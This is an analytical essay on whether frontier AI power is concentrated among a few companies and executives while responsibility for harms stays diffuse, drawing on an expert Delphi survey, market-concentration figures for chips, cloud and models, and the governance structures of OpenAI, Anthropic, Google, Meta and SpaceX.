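# Concentrated power and diffuse responsibility in advanced AI

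## The argument and what it claims

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. A few executives at each decide what to build, how much to test it and when to release it. Critics of the industry argue that this power comes without matching responsibility. They say a small group can endanger everyone else, and every party that might have prevented the danger can blame another.

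Some of the executives say much the same about themselves. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, head of the rival company OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," as Rogelberg reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2026). On a podcast with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath in February 2026, he said that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, also quotes him on the "certain randomness" in who ends up leading these companies.

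Chance may well explain why Amodei and Altman in particular are in their position, but it does less to explain why so few people are. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, points to cost, arguing that systems keep getting bigger and more expensive, so the few parties able to afford them may capture all the value they produce. On that account, concentration could be the "default path", though not an inevitable one.

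The lack of a regulator matters more than the fact that nobody elects the leaders of AI companies. Nobody elects the head of a drug company either, but a drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it sells anything. At the time of the *60 Minutes* interview, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test for safety, which left the companies and their leaders largely to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

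### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A frontier company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is one that trains frontier models. Because the frontier moves, a company can lose its place there if it doesn't improve its models.

Accountability means having to explain one's decisions to someone who can impose consequences. Amodei explained himself to Cooper, but this did not make him accountable to Cooper, who could not impose consequences.

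Responsibility includes a duty to take precautions before harm occurs and a duty to explain, repair or pay afterwards. These duties can fall on different parties. A regulator may have a duty to prevent an accident but owe the victims nothing if one happens, while a company may have to compensate people for a harm that no rule required it to guard against. Responsibility becomes diffuse when so many parties share a duty or a fault that none acts on it or answers for it.

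A collective-action problem is a situation in which everyone would gain if everyone cooperated, but each has a reason not to. The usual example is fishermen emptying a lake. They would all be better off if they all caught less, but one who catches less alone leaves more fish for the others.

### The premises

Critics rarely set the argument out in full. Put in order, it runs:

1. A few people control frontier AI.
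2. Competition pushes each of them to continue, including those who would rather slow down.
3. Each treats restraint as someone else's decision.
4. No outside body can reliably make them stop, or make them pay for harm.
5. So society is unprepared for serious harm.

The claim that a few people control advanced AI combines two claims, that few companies work at the frontier and that few people inside each company make the decisions. A lasting gap between these companies' models and everyone else's would support the first claim. Evidence that others can imitate the models cheaply would count against it, as would strong open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter them. Founders whom no board can overrule would support the second claim, while cases where directors, investors or staff stopped a launch would count against it. Market share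 on its own is weak evidence of control, since a company can dominate sales of a product that anyone could copy.

In a working paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and counts only money and physics as constraints on either (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Amodei has spoken of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Such testimony is weak evidence, because a rival is convenient to blame. An executive who wants revenue or a successful stock market listing would press on even without competitors, and the two motives look alike from outside. A company dropping a safeguard soon after a rival's launch would be better evidence of competitive pressure, while a company holding back a finished model and keeping its customers would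 be evidence against it.

The evidence for passing the decision on comes from comparing what people say with what they do. *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed, while Washington and Beijing declined. If the companies really do face a collective-action problem, asking a government to bind all of them is sensible, so not every such appeal is an evasion. A sincere appeal differs from an excuse in that the company takes the precautions within its own reach while it waits.

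A US government order in June 2026 weakened the premise that there is no outside authority, because it showed that an outside body can quickly make a frontier company withdraw a product. Ferguson's paper, dated 2 June, claims that neither race was in any meaningful sense regulated. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with the order, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Newsday (2026) called the order the government's most significant step to date to restrict access to the most advanced models.

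The premise holds only because of the word "reliably". The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared. Both advocates and opponents of AI regulation criticized the order, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026). By 1 July Fable 5 was back online worldwide, and the company and the administration had reached what Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) describes as a fragile truce. The government exercised power, but not through a rule that companies could have read beforehand or citizens could have invoked.

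The more orderly arrangements, by contrast, lack outside enforcement. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* describes a presidential order on reviewing new models that is voluntary for companies and gives nobody a right to enforce it. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that a White House commitment of 29 September 2026, which the companies' executives signed as "morally binding", leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Published rules that carried penalties and applied to more than one company would count heavily against the premise, as would court rulings that made developers pay.

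The conclusion, **unpreparedness**, does not quite follow from the four premises. All four could be true even if companies happened to take good precautions or society had sturdy defences. CBS News counted about 60 research teams inside Anthropic working on threats, safeguards and economic effects. The conclusion follows only if voluntary work like this falls short and hospitals, power grids and governments couldn't absorb what gets past it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that, in arguments built this way, an initial failure, its spread, the failure of a barrier and the loss of any way to recover each need their own explanation. Evidence for one step does not automatically carry over to the rest, so proof that the industry is concentrated does not establish that it is about to hurt anyone.

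### Rhodes's version

*Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (Rhodes, 2026), published on 26 September 2026, is one of the fuller recent statements of the argument. Ben Rhodes, who was a deputy national security adviser under President Obama, begins with a chain of deferral in which company leaders say only the government can slow them down, and the government says the market will set the pace. The market, in his account, rests on a belief that things will somehow work out. Industry and government both say they could not stop even if they wanted to, because of China.

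Rhodes then criticizes leaders such as Amodei, who keep warning about AI while building it, as if they had no power over the companies they created. He calls this "an illusion" because workable measures have been under discussion for years: standard safety tests before release, mandatory reports of worrying incidents, bans on some uses, and a requirement that systems stay under human control. The more a system can act on its own, the more he wants its builders to prove that people can still control it. If the government won't regulate, he wants the companies to agree among themselves on a pause or a significant slowdown.

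Neither of Rhodes's remedies asks one firm to stop alone, which counts against the strongest reading of his claim. An executive can plainly stop his own company, but doing so might not slow the technology, and Rhodes's proposals suggest that he also doubts it would. He does expose the error of going from "we cannot end the race by ourselves" to "we cannot do anything". His examples of harm, which include Houthi forces faking an enemy commander's voice, mostly show that AI is dangerous when careless or hostile people use it. They offer little evidence about who could have restrained its makers.

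The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, makes a similar charge against governments. It argues that portraying the race to build human-level AI as having its own momentum gives governments an excuse not to act, while the US government has used investment, executive authority and deliberate inaction to push American firms ahead.

Other critics accept that a few people hold the power but distrust the warnings. Stoller (2026) argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how they are governed. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, went further when Anthropic publicised an AI-run cyberattack in November 2025. He accused the company of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. In this case, he said, the rules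 would regulate open models out of existence. Amodei answers that warning about risks does not serve Anthropic's commercial interest. Either way, a new outside authority would fix little if the companies wrote its rules.

### What 272 experts thought

The broadest survey of specialist opinion on these questions is Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 finished all three. For each of 24 risks, the experts who claimed knowledge of it divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than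 $100 billion in losses, or global democratic collapse. The experts made each assessment twice, once assuming business as usual until 2030 and once assuming that companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger.

| Risk | Mean severity (of 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
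| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | not among the five above 10% |

Power centralisation came fourth of the 24, but only five hundredths of a point separated first from fifth, so the exact rank means nothing. The last two columns show that competitive dynamics, the racing in the second premise, started slightly lower than power centralisation and fell further. The panel seems to have thought racing would be easier to reduce than concentrated power. One member called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies developing AI are also best placed to collect its benefits. Another thought the industry could reduce racing with fairly easy steps, such as a mutual insurance company through which developers would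 police one another. The comparison is loose because the researchers left "pragmatic" vague, so different experts will have imagined different policies.

These percentages are the judgements of panellists who study AI risk but have no record of predicting it. Saeri and colleagues note that in earlier work such specialists often gave far higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with proven forecasting skill. Only the 80 panellists who claimed expertise in power centralisation could rate its severity, and people who study a danger may be the ones most alarmed by it. Responses from the whole panel partly ease that worry. When asked for their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%, though more than three-quarters left it out.

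The category is also wider than the first premise because it covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as the concentration of power, so an expert worried only about inequality could have scored it high. The study can establish that many informed people take the parts of the argument seriously, but not that those parts combine as the argument requires, which the researchers did not ask about.

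### Few deciders, and nobody to blame

The argument is that too few people make the decisions about advanced AI and that too little blame falls on anyone for the results. These claims seem to conflict, because if only a dozen people decide, one would expect it to be easy to work out who was at fault.

Power over advanced AI can be concentrated while responsibility is diffuse, most likely because the two are different things. Few organizations have the power to build the systems, but many share the duty to prevent harm. Suppose a hospital's AI system gives a patient dangerous advice. A frontier company trained the model, a software firm adapted it, the hospital bought it, a doctor relied on it, and a regulator allowed all of this. Only the frontier company could have changed the model itself, but each of the five could have done something, so each can truthfully say that others could have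 too.

The Delphi panel's answers on responsibility partly support this. For nearly all the risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. They rated members of the public near the top for vulnerability but low for responsibility. Specialists therefore do not find it especially hard to say who ought to act, though their written comments vary. One expert held developers primarily responsible because they decide the design, while another put governments ahead of private companies. A third, discussing overreliance, blamed firms that buy a model and ignore the available safeguards. A fourth, discussing the loss of human agency, held the user primarily responsible. The comments differ partly because they address different risks, and partly because Saeri and colleagues combined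 obligation, capability and causal influence in a single rating.

Sharing a duty can help, because several parties guarding against the same failure will catch more than one would. Engineers build in layers of defence for this reason. But sharing can also produce what Saeri and colleagues, borrowing a term, call an accountability sink, where a responsibility shared by many ends up held by nobody. They think the two groups at the top of the list could weaken together, because competition penalises careful developers and tempts them to press the government for looser rules. Oversight would then weaken just when developers most need it.

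If that is right, people can identify the responsible party but nobody has the standing to hold it to account, so accountability fails at a later stage than the paradox suggests. Cases where a single developer was the only party that could realistically have prevented the harm would test this. The critics have a point if developers regularly escape consequences in such cases. But if most harms involve a hospital that ignored a warning or a user who switched off a safeguard, spreading the blame is accurate.

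## How AI development is concentrated in a few companies

The claim that few companies work at the frontier combines several claims about different stages of a long supply chain. One company designs the chips and another makes them. Cloud companies install them in data centres and rent them out. A developer then needs money, data and skilled staff to train a model, and a way to get it to users. Chip manufacturing is close to a monopoly, while cloud computing is considerably more competitive than people generally think.

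### Measuring concentration

Economists commonly use two numbers to measure market concentration. The four-firm share adds up the market shares of the four largest companies. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index squares each company's percentage share and adds the results. It runs from nearly zero for a market of very many tiny firms to 10,000 (100 squared) for a monopoly.

If four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a hypothetical market, the four-firm share is 100% and the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. That is well above 1,800, the level above which the US antitrust agencies have classed a market as highly concentrated since their 2023 merger guidelines. It is also above the 2,500 threshold they used from 2010.

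Squaring the shares gives extra weight to big companies. If one firm held 97% and three others held 1% each, the four-firm share would still be 100%, but the index would rise to 9,412. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 in the first market and barely more than one in the second.

Both measures have two limitations that matter a lot in AI. They depend on how the market is defined, and they don't account for a supplier's stake in its customer.

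### From chip to user

Nvidia is the main designer of the chips that train and run AI models, but Google has become a substantial second. Google holds around 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to *Who owns the world's compute?* by the research organisation Epoch AI. About three-quarters of that comes from TPUs, the chips Google designs itself, so the TPUs it holds make up roughly 19% of the world total. The other large cloud companies rely mostly on Nvidia. Google has also begun to compete for Nvidia's customers by selling complete TPU systems. These sales contributed meaningfully to its cloud revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026).

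Nvidia and Google leave manufacturing to foundries, factories that make chips to other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9%, SMIC of China 5.4% and UMC of Taiwan 3.9%, according to TrendForce's fuller ranking in 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026). The four-firm share is 87.7%. The squares of those four shares add up to 5,335, and the smaller foundries could add fewer than 50 points, so the index is nearly three times the American threshold. These figures include chips for phones and laptops. TSMC's share of AI chips alone is probably higher, since UMC and several others mostly make older kinds of chip, while AI orders helped keep TSMC's advanced production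 lines full.

Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all their computing power from cloud companies. Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon had 26% of that market, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, according to Synergy Research Group data in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). The four largest hold 65%, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 1,360, well below the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Concentration seems to have fallen slightly over the year, because Amazon lost three percentage points and Google gained three, making the leaders more equal in size.

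But cloud spending covers everything from company websites to video storage. Ownership of AI chips is a narrower measure, and it has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In the same data, Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. These shares are approximate because the data omit some chips and compare the rest by their top speeds.

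Total capital spending on AI is easier to measure than each company's share of it. This spending was on course to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output, according to a summary of an Epoch AI essay (clawdbytes, 2026). Nvidia's four or five largest customers supplied about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures collected by Epoch AI. Few other companies could raise such sums. *Market Actors*, an undated analysis of competition in AI, puts the combined stock market value of seven American technology companies at $22 trillion, about 19% of the world total. That figure is only a rough guide to who can pay for AI, because the seven include Apple and Tesla, and a company can't spend its market value.

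Market shares mean little for data, because many companies can train on the same text. Control of data can still make other kinds of concentration worse. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero. Most of its value then goes to whoever can collect and process it on a large scale, and little to the journalists or researchers who produced it. AI strengthens this effect by making it easier to extract value from public information. Vincent, Prewitt and Li want producers to bargain as a group over the use of their work. Their argument about incentives is theoretical, and they don't measure how much of the value AI companies have captured.

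The evidence on skilled staff also shows a trend rather than the share each company employs. Around 2012, researchers found that they could substantially improve existing methods just by adding data and computing power, and the AI Now Institute describes how technology giants then hired people who could do this. Universities have struggled to keep up. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that researchers without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier systems. Staff are a less secure asset than chips, though, because they can leave, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did.

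OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's working AI computing power, counting research, training and the running of finished models. OpenAI alone accounted for about 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The leading developers' share could grow quickly. In a scenario relayed by clawdbytes, Anthropic and OpenAI quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share would then grow by a third annually and reach about 80% within five years. This is more an arithmetic exercise than a forecast. The big cloud companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, which limits how long any of their customers can keep quadrupling their computing power.

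The last layer is distribution. Many businesses reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their own software send it requests. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counted four substantive providers of closed models sold this way in its review of trends after 2025. If four companies hold a whole market, the index is at least 2,500, so this market would pass the American threshold whatever their exact shares. It is debatable whether this is a separate market, because a business can often use an open-weight model instead. Shares of ordinary users are even harder to interpret, since the same person may use several chatbots in a day. A company that already owns an operating system, a search engine or an office suite has an advantage in distribution because it can put its model in front of existing customers, who may find it costly to move their files and retrain their staff.

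### What keeps the leaders ahead

Training a frontier model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays before serving any customers and which stays the same however many it serves. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. A company with 100 million paying users has to recover $10 from each, while a rival with one million has to recover $1,000. The full cost is well above that of a single training run because it includes failed experiments, engineers' salaries and data-centre space reserved years ahead. Larger companies' advantage is weaker in AI than in ordinary software, because answering questions also uses expensive chips, and that cost rises with every user.

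Marciniak describes a loop in which computing power produces better models, better models attract customers, and customers' money buys more computing power. At first, investors had to pay for the next model because the companies were losing money. In its 2025 report, the AI Now Institute put OpenAI's recent losses at $5 billion and Anthropic's at $5.6 billion. Revenue has since grown quickly at both companies, and it now helps them expand their computing power faster than the rest of the world. Paying customers may also provide feedback that is hard to buy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies a technical area in which closed developers could outdo open-weight models, possibly by training directly on feedback from users.

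Cloud companies reinforce the loop by investing in their own customers. Microsoft has backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have backed Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI buys computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic buys much of its computing power from Google and Amazon. Some of the money Amazon invests in Anthropic can therefore return as payment for Amazon's data centres, while Amazon keeps its stake. The Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that demand from Anthropic had helped Amazon's cloud business achieve its best performance since 2022.

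These links make the industry more concentrated than it looks from a list of separate companies. A new developer without a backer may have to rent chips from a company that profits from its rivals. Anthropic is still a separate company from Amazon, however, and its two big suppliers, Amazon and Google, compete with each other. Google also sells a model that competes with Anthropic's.

AI may also speed up AI research. Developers use their models to write code and run experiments, and a company can use its best model internally before anyone outside can buy it. If the models help substantially, a company with a slightly better model does research faster and extends its lead with the next one. A rival might not be able to catch up just by spending more money. Followers should then fall further behind over time, and the record of open-weight models offers a rough check on whether they have.

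### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight release since May 2024, he took the model's score on an index that combines several tests and found the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high. The lag is the number of days between the two releases.

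The most important recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. It matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 points, compared with 337 for Kimi and 323 for Ergo.

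Earlier releases had similar lags. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. The lag has not grown steadily, which counts against a runaway lead. But if progress has sped up, the same number of days can mean a larger difference in ability. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. An advantage from AI-assisted research would appear first in those private models.

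Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of capabilities. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which measures models by the length of task they can complete, the lag is about 4.4 months. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but trends in AI seldom stay that steady, and Mozilla campaigns for open technology. In cybersecurity, where a capable model could do outsiders serious damage, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

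A lead of a few months gives little protection against competitors, and it is even less impressive given that Chinese companies own so few AI chips, though they can rent others. However, following is easier than leading, partly because developers can train new models on the output of the best existing ones, a practice that Vincent and colleagues mention. A follower that depends on the leader's output can stay close behind without ever being able to overtake it.

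Cheaper open models also limit what the leading companies can charge. On 1 September 2026, the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much, according to Mozilla. Once an open model can do a job adequately, the price of that job tends to fall sharply. The leading companies keep their prices high by making models that can do harder work, so they have to keep improving their models to stay profitable.

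The leading company has also changed over time. In SemiAnalysis's history of open models, other developers were chasing OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024, whereas Anthropic led Raschka's ranking at the end of 2026. A change of leader is weaker evidence of an open industry than it seems, because the lead can pass among the same half a dozen companies without a new one joining them. The AI Now Institute complained in 2025 that the main companies had hardly changed in two years.

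SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, and Anthropic both appeared in Synergy's top ten cloud providers for the first time in the third quarter, with 3% and 2% of the market. Both already build frontier models, so their arrival makes the cloud market less concentrated but gives existing AI companies control of another layer of the industry. Haranas reports that Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle for profits and some to merge or sell up. Amazon's Ergo, America's best open-weight model, has a similar mixed effect on concentration. Anyone may download it, but most people who want to run a model that large will have to rent chips, and Amazon is the world's largest cloud company.

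### Market share and power over outsiders

Competition protects customers because they can go elsewhere, but the critics worry mainly about people who may not be customers. If ten chemical companies of equal size had plants along the same river and charged low prices, their market would score only 1,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration, but any of them could still poison the town downstream. Being able to switch suppliers would not protect the town's residents.

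Frontier AI companies could have power that market share doesn't measure. A company with five strong rivals can still release a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, including hospitals that never bought anything from it. Even a three-month lead lets a developer decide alone, during that time, whether to release a new capability to the public and how much to test it first. How much of that decision one executive can make depends on the company's internal rules.

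Marciniak is concerned with a different kind of power, which he calls private governance, where a company's terms of service or technical choices work like public rules for people who depend on it. He thinks the danger is greatest when an important service is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and users have no effective way to challenge them. More competition would help because users could leave, but it would do much less for the town on the river.

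A company with a near-monopoly can have little say over how people use its product. TSMC, which makes nearly all advanced AI chips, does not decide what a chatbot tells a teenager or when a company releases a model. It could hold up everyone's production at once, which gives it a lot of leverage but only a crude way to control AI.

### The most concentrated layers

| Market | Largest company | Four largest | Herfindahl-Hirschman index |
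|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries, second quarter of 2026 | 72.5% | 87.7% | about 5,350 |
| Closed models sold through an API, if only four providers count | not known | 100% | at least 2,500 |
| Cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | 26% | 65% | about 1,360 |

Chip manufacturing is by far the most concentrated layer. Chip design is probably second, although Google's growing chip sales could make it less concentrated. Frontier training is next if one counts only closed models, but it ranks lower if a model three months behind is a good enough substitute. Such a model is good enough to summarise a company's emails, but a three-month lead could decide whether a bank finds the flaws in its software before criminals do.

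Cloud computing as a whole is less concentrated than any of these layers, though ownership of the AI chips within it is becoming more concentrated. Data and skilled staff can't be ranked with confidence. The statistics therefore support the critics' first premise most strongly in the layer where companies have the least say over what AI does, so the case that a few developers hold dangerous power has to rest mainly on what each of them can do before the others catch up.

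## Who holds the power to decide inside those companies

In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay in which he called AI companies the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" to write as the head of such a company. He thought the governance of AI companies deserved "a lot of scrutiny" because they control large data centres, know best how to use frontier models and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

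Charters, share classes and the rules for appointing directors determine who can legally stop a release. They are a much poorer guide to who could stop one and withstand the reaction from staff, investors and politicians.

### The path of a release

Companies differ in the details, but the research lead usually decides when a new model has finished training and is good enough to offer, and can delay it for weeks by asking for another round of training. The safety team then tests the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and writes a report with a recommendation. The team can delay a release by finding a problem or by not finishing its tests, but it generally can't forbid one.

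At OpenAI, the evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that also only advises. Under the company's published Preparedness Framework, management then decides, and a board committee can overrule it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2024 and 2025 versions, left the decision to the chief executive and one designated officer. At both companies, the chief executive is therefore the first person in the chain with real power to say no.

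Directors can order a chief executive to hold a model back, and can dismiss one who refuses. But they depend on managers and staff to tell them what is happening. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

The owners are at the end of the chain. They don't normally give orders about products, but whoever elects the directors can replace them with more compliant ones. The people with the most formal power over a model are therefore furthest from those who know most about it, and may hear about a problem late or not at all.

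### Control on paper

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. In the restructuring of October 2025, the foundation took only about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but kept the right to appoint and replace the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even one that the company's risk thresholds allow. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

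OpenAI agreed to these terms with Delaware's attorney general, so they are firmer than a voluntary promise. Their weak point is that the charity and the company had nearly the same directors at the time of the restructuring, including Altman, so the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of share that lets them elect some of its directors. Anthropic designed the arrangement in 2023 so that the trustees would eventually elect a majority of the board. They can't veto a release themselves, only elect directors who might. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

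Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and according to Görgen it was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion. A listing would change who can enforce its public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue the directors of an unlisted benefit corporation for neglecting that purpose only if they hold at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $40 billion at a $2 trillion valuation. Once the shares trade on an exchange, $2 million worth is enough. A small pension fund could then sue, though the courts give directors a lot of latitude. Someone who is harmed by a model but owns no shares still couldn't sue on this ground.

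Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns shares that carry ten votes each. These gave him about 61% of the votes, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement to shareholders, though he owned a far smaller share of the company. He can elect the whole board, so no board can remove him against his will. The September 2026 White House pledge leaves audits to company boards, so Meta's auditors would report to directors whom Zuckerberg can replace.

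Google's parent company, Alphabet, also has ten-vote shares, but two founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold them. They have slightly more than half of the votes between them, and neither has a majority alone. Together they could remove the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. This gives Google a check on its chief executive that Meta lacks, though it depends on Page and Brin staying attentive to the company.

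Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by 2024. It is now part of SpaceX, which Musk also runs. As a private company, SpaceX told the Federal Communications Commission that he held somewhat less than half of its shares but nearly four-fifths of the votes. Going public doesn't necessarily dilute this kind of control, since Google and Meta both kept their founders' extra votes when they listed.

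| Company | Who can replace the directors | Who could overrule the chief executive on a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's safety committee, or the board |
| Anthropic | The trust for its seats, shareholders for the rest | The board |
| Google | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody he cannot replace |
| SpaceX | Musk | Nobody he cannot replace |

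OpenAI has the strongest outside check of the five companies on paper, but its board's formal power has also failed the most publicly.

### The removal of Sam Altman in 2023

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 had about as much legal power as a board can have. OpenAI was then a charity with a for-profit subsidiary. The charity had no shareholders, so its directors chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman, explaining only that he "was not consistently candid" with them.

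Sam Altman was back at OpenAI within five days of his dismissal. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Besides loyalty, employees had a financial motive, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was now in doubt. The directors could have held out and kept legal control of the charity, but the staff's departure would have left them very little to run. Three of the four who had voted against Altman left the board.

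There is little evidence for the common view that this was a safety board trying and failing to stop a reckless company. A law firm that reviewed the episode attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, and did not find that it arose from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The board also explained its decision very badly. A board that had published proof that a particular model was dangerous might have kept the support of much of the staff, and perhaps even some investors.

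The episode shows that the leverage came from the staff's ability to leave and a rich partner's readiness to employ them. The 2025 restructuring gave OpenAI's overseers clearer powers, but it didn't change either of these things.

### Jensen Huang's eleven days

A second test came in November 2026 at Nvidia, which has a more conventional board. Nvidia designs chips and isn't a frontier company, but its founder, Jensen Huang, dominates it as thoroughly as anyone dominates an AI laboratory. Nvidia's 2025 proxy statement listed his stake at less than 4% of the stock. His shares carry one vote each, like all the others, so the board was legally free to run the company without him.

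On 12 November, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. He left under pressure over extramarital affairs, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily (Xinhua, *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director*, 2026). The board was also investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Its independent members hired a former acting US attorney and his law firm to investigate. Within a week the board set up a committee on export controls, and the company's trade compliance team would report to it (Bonifacic, *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*, 2026). On 18 November the new chair, Harvey Jones, ruled out Huang's return.

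Five days later the same board voted unanimously to bring him back.

The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* describes shareholders, thousands of employees and well-known Silicon Valley figures clamouring for Huang's return. Peck (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, reports that his departure had pushed the stock market into a correction and that Nvidia's shares rose nearly 29% in premarket trading on news of his reinstatement.

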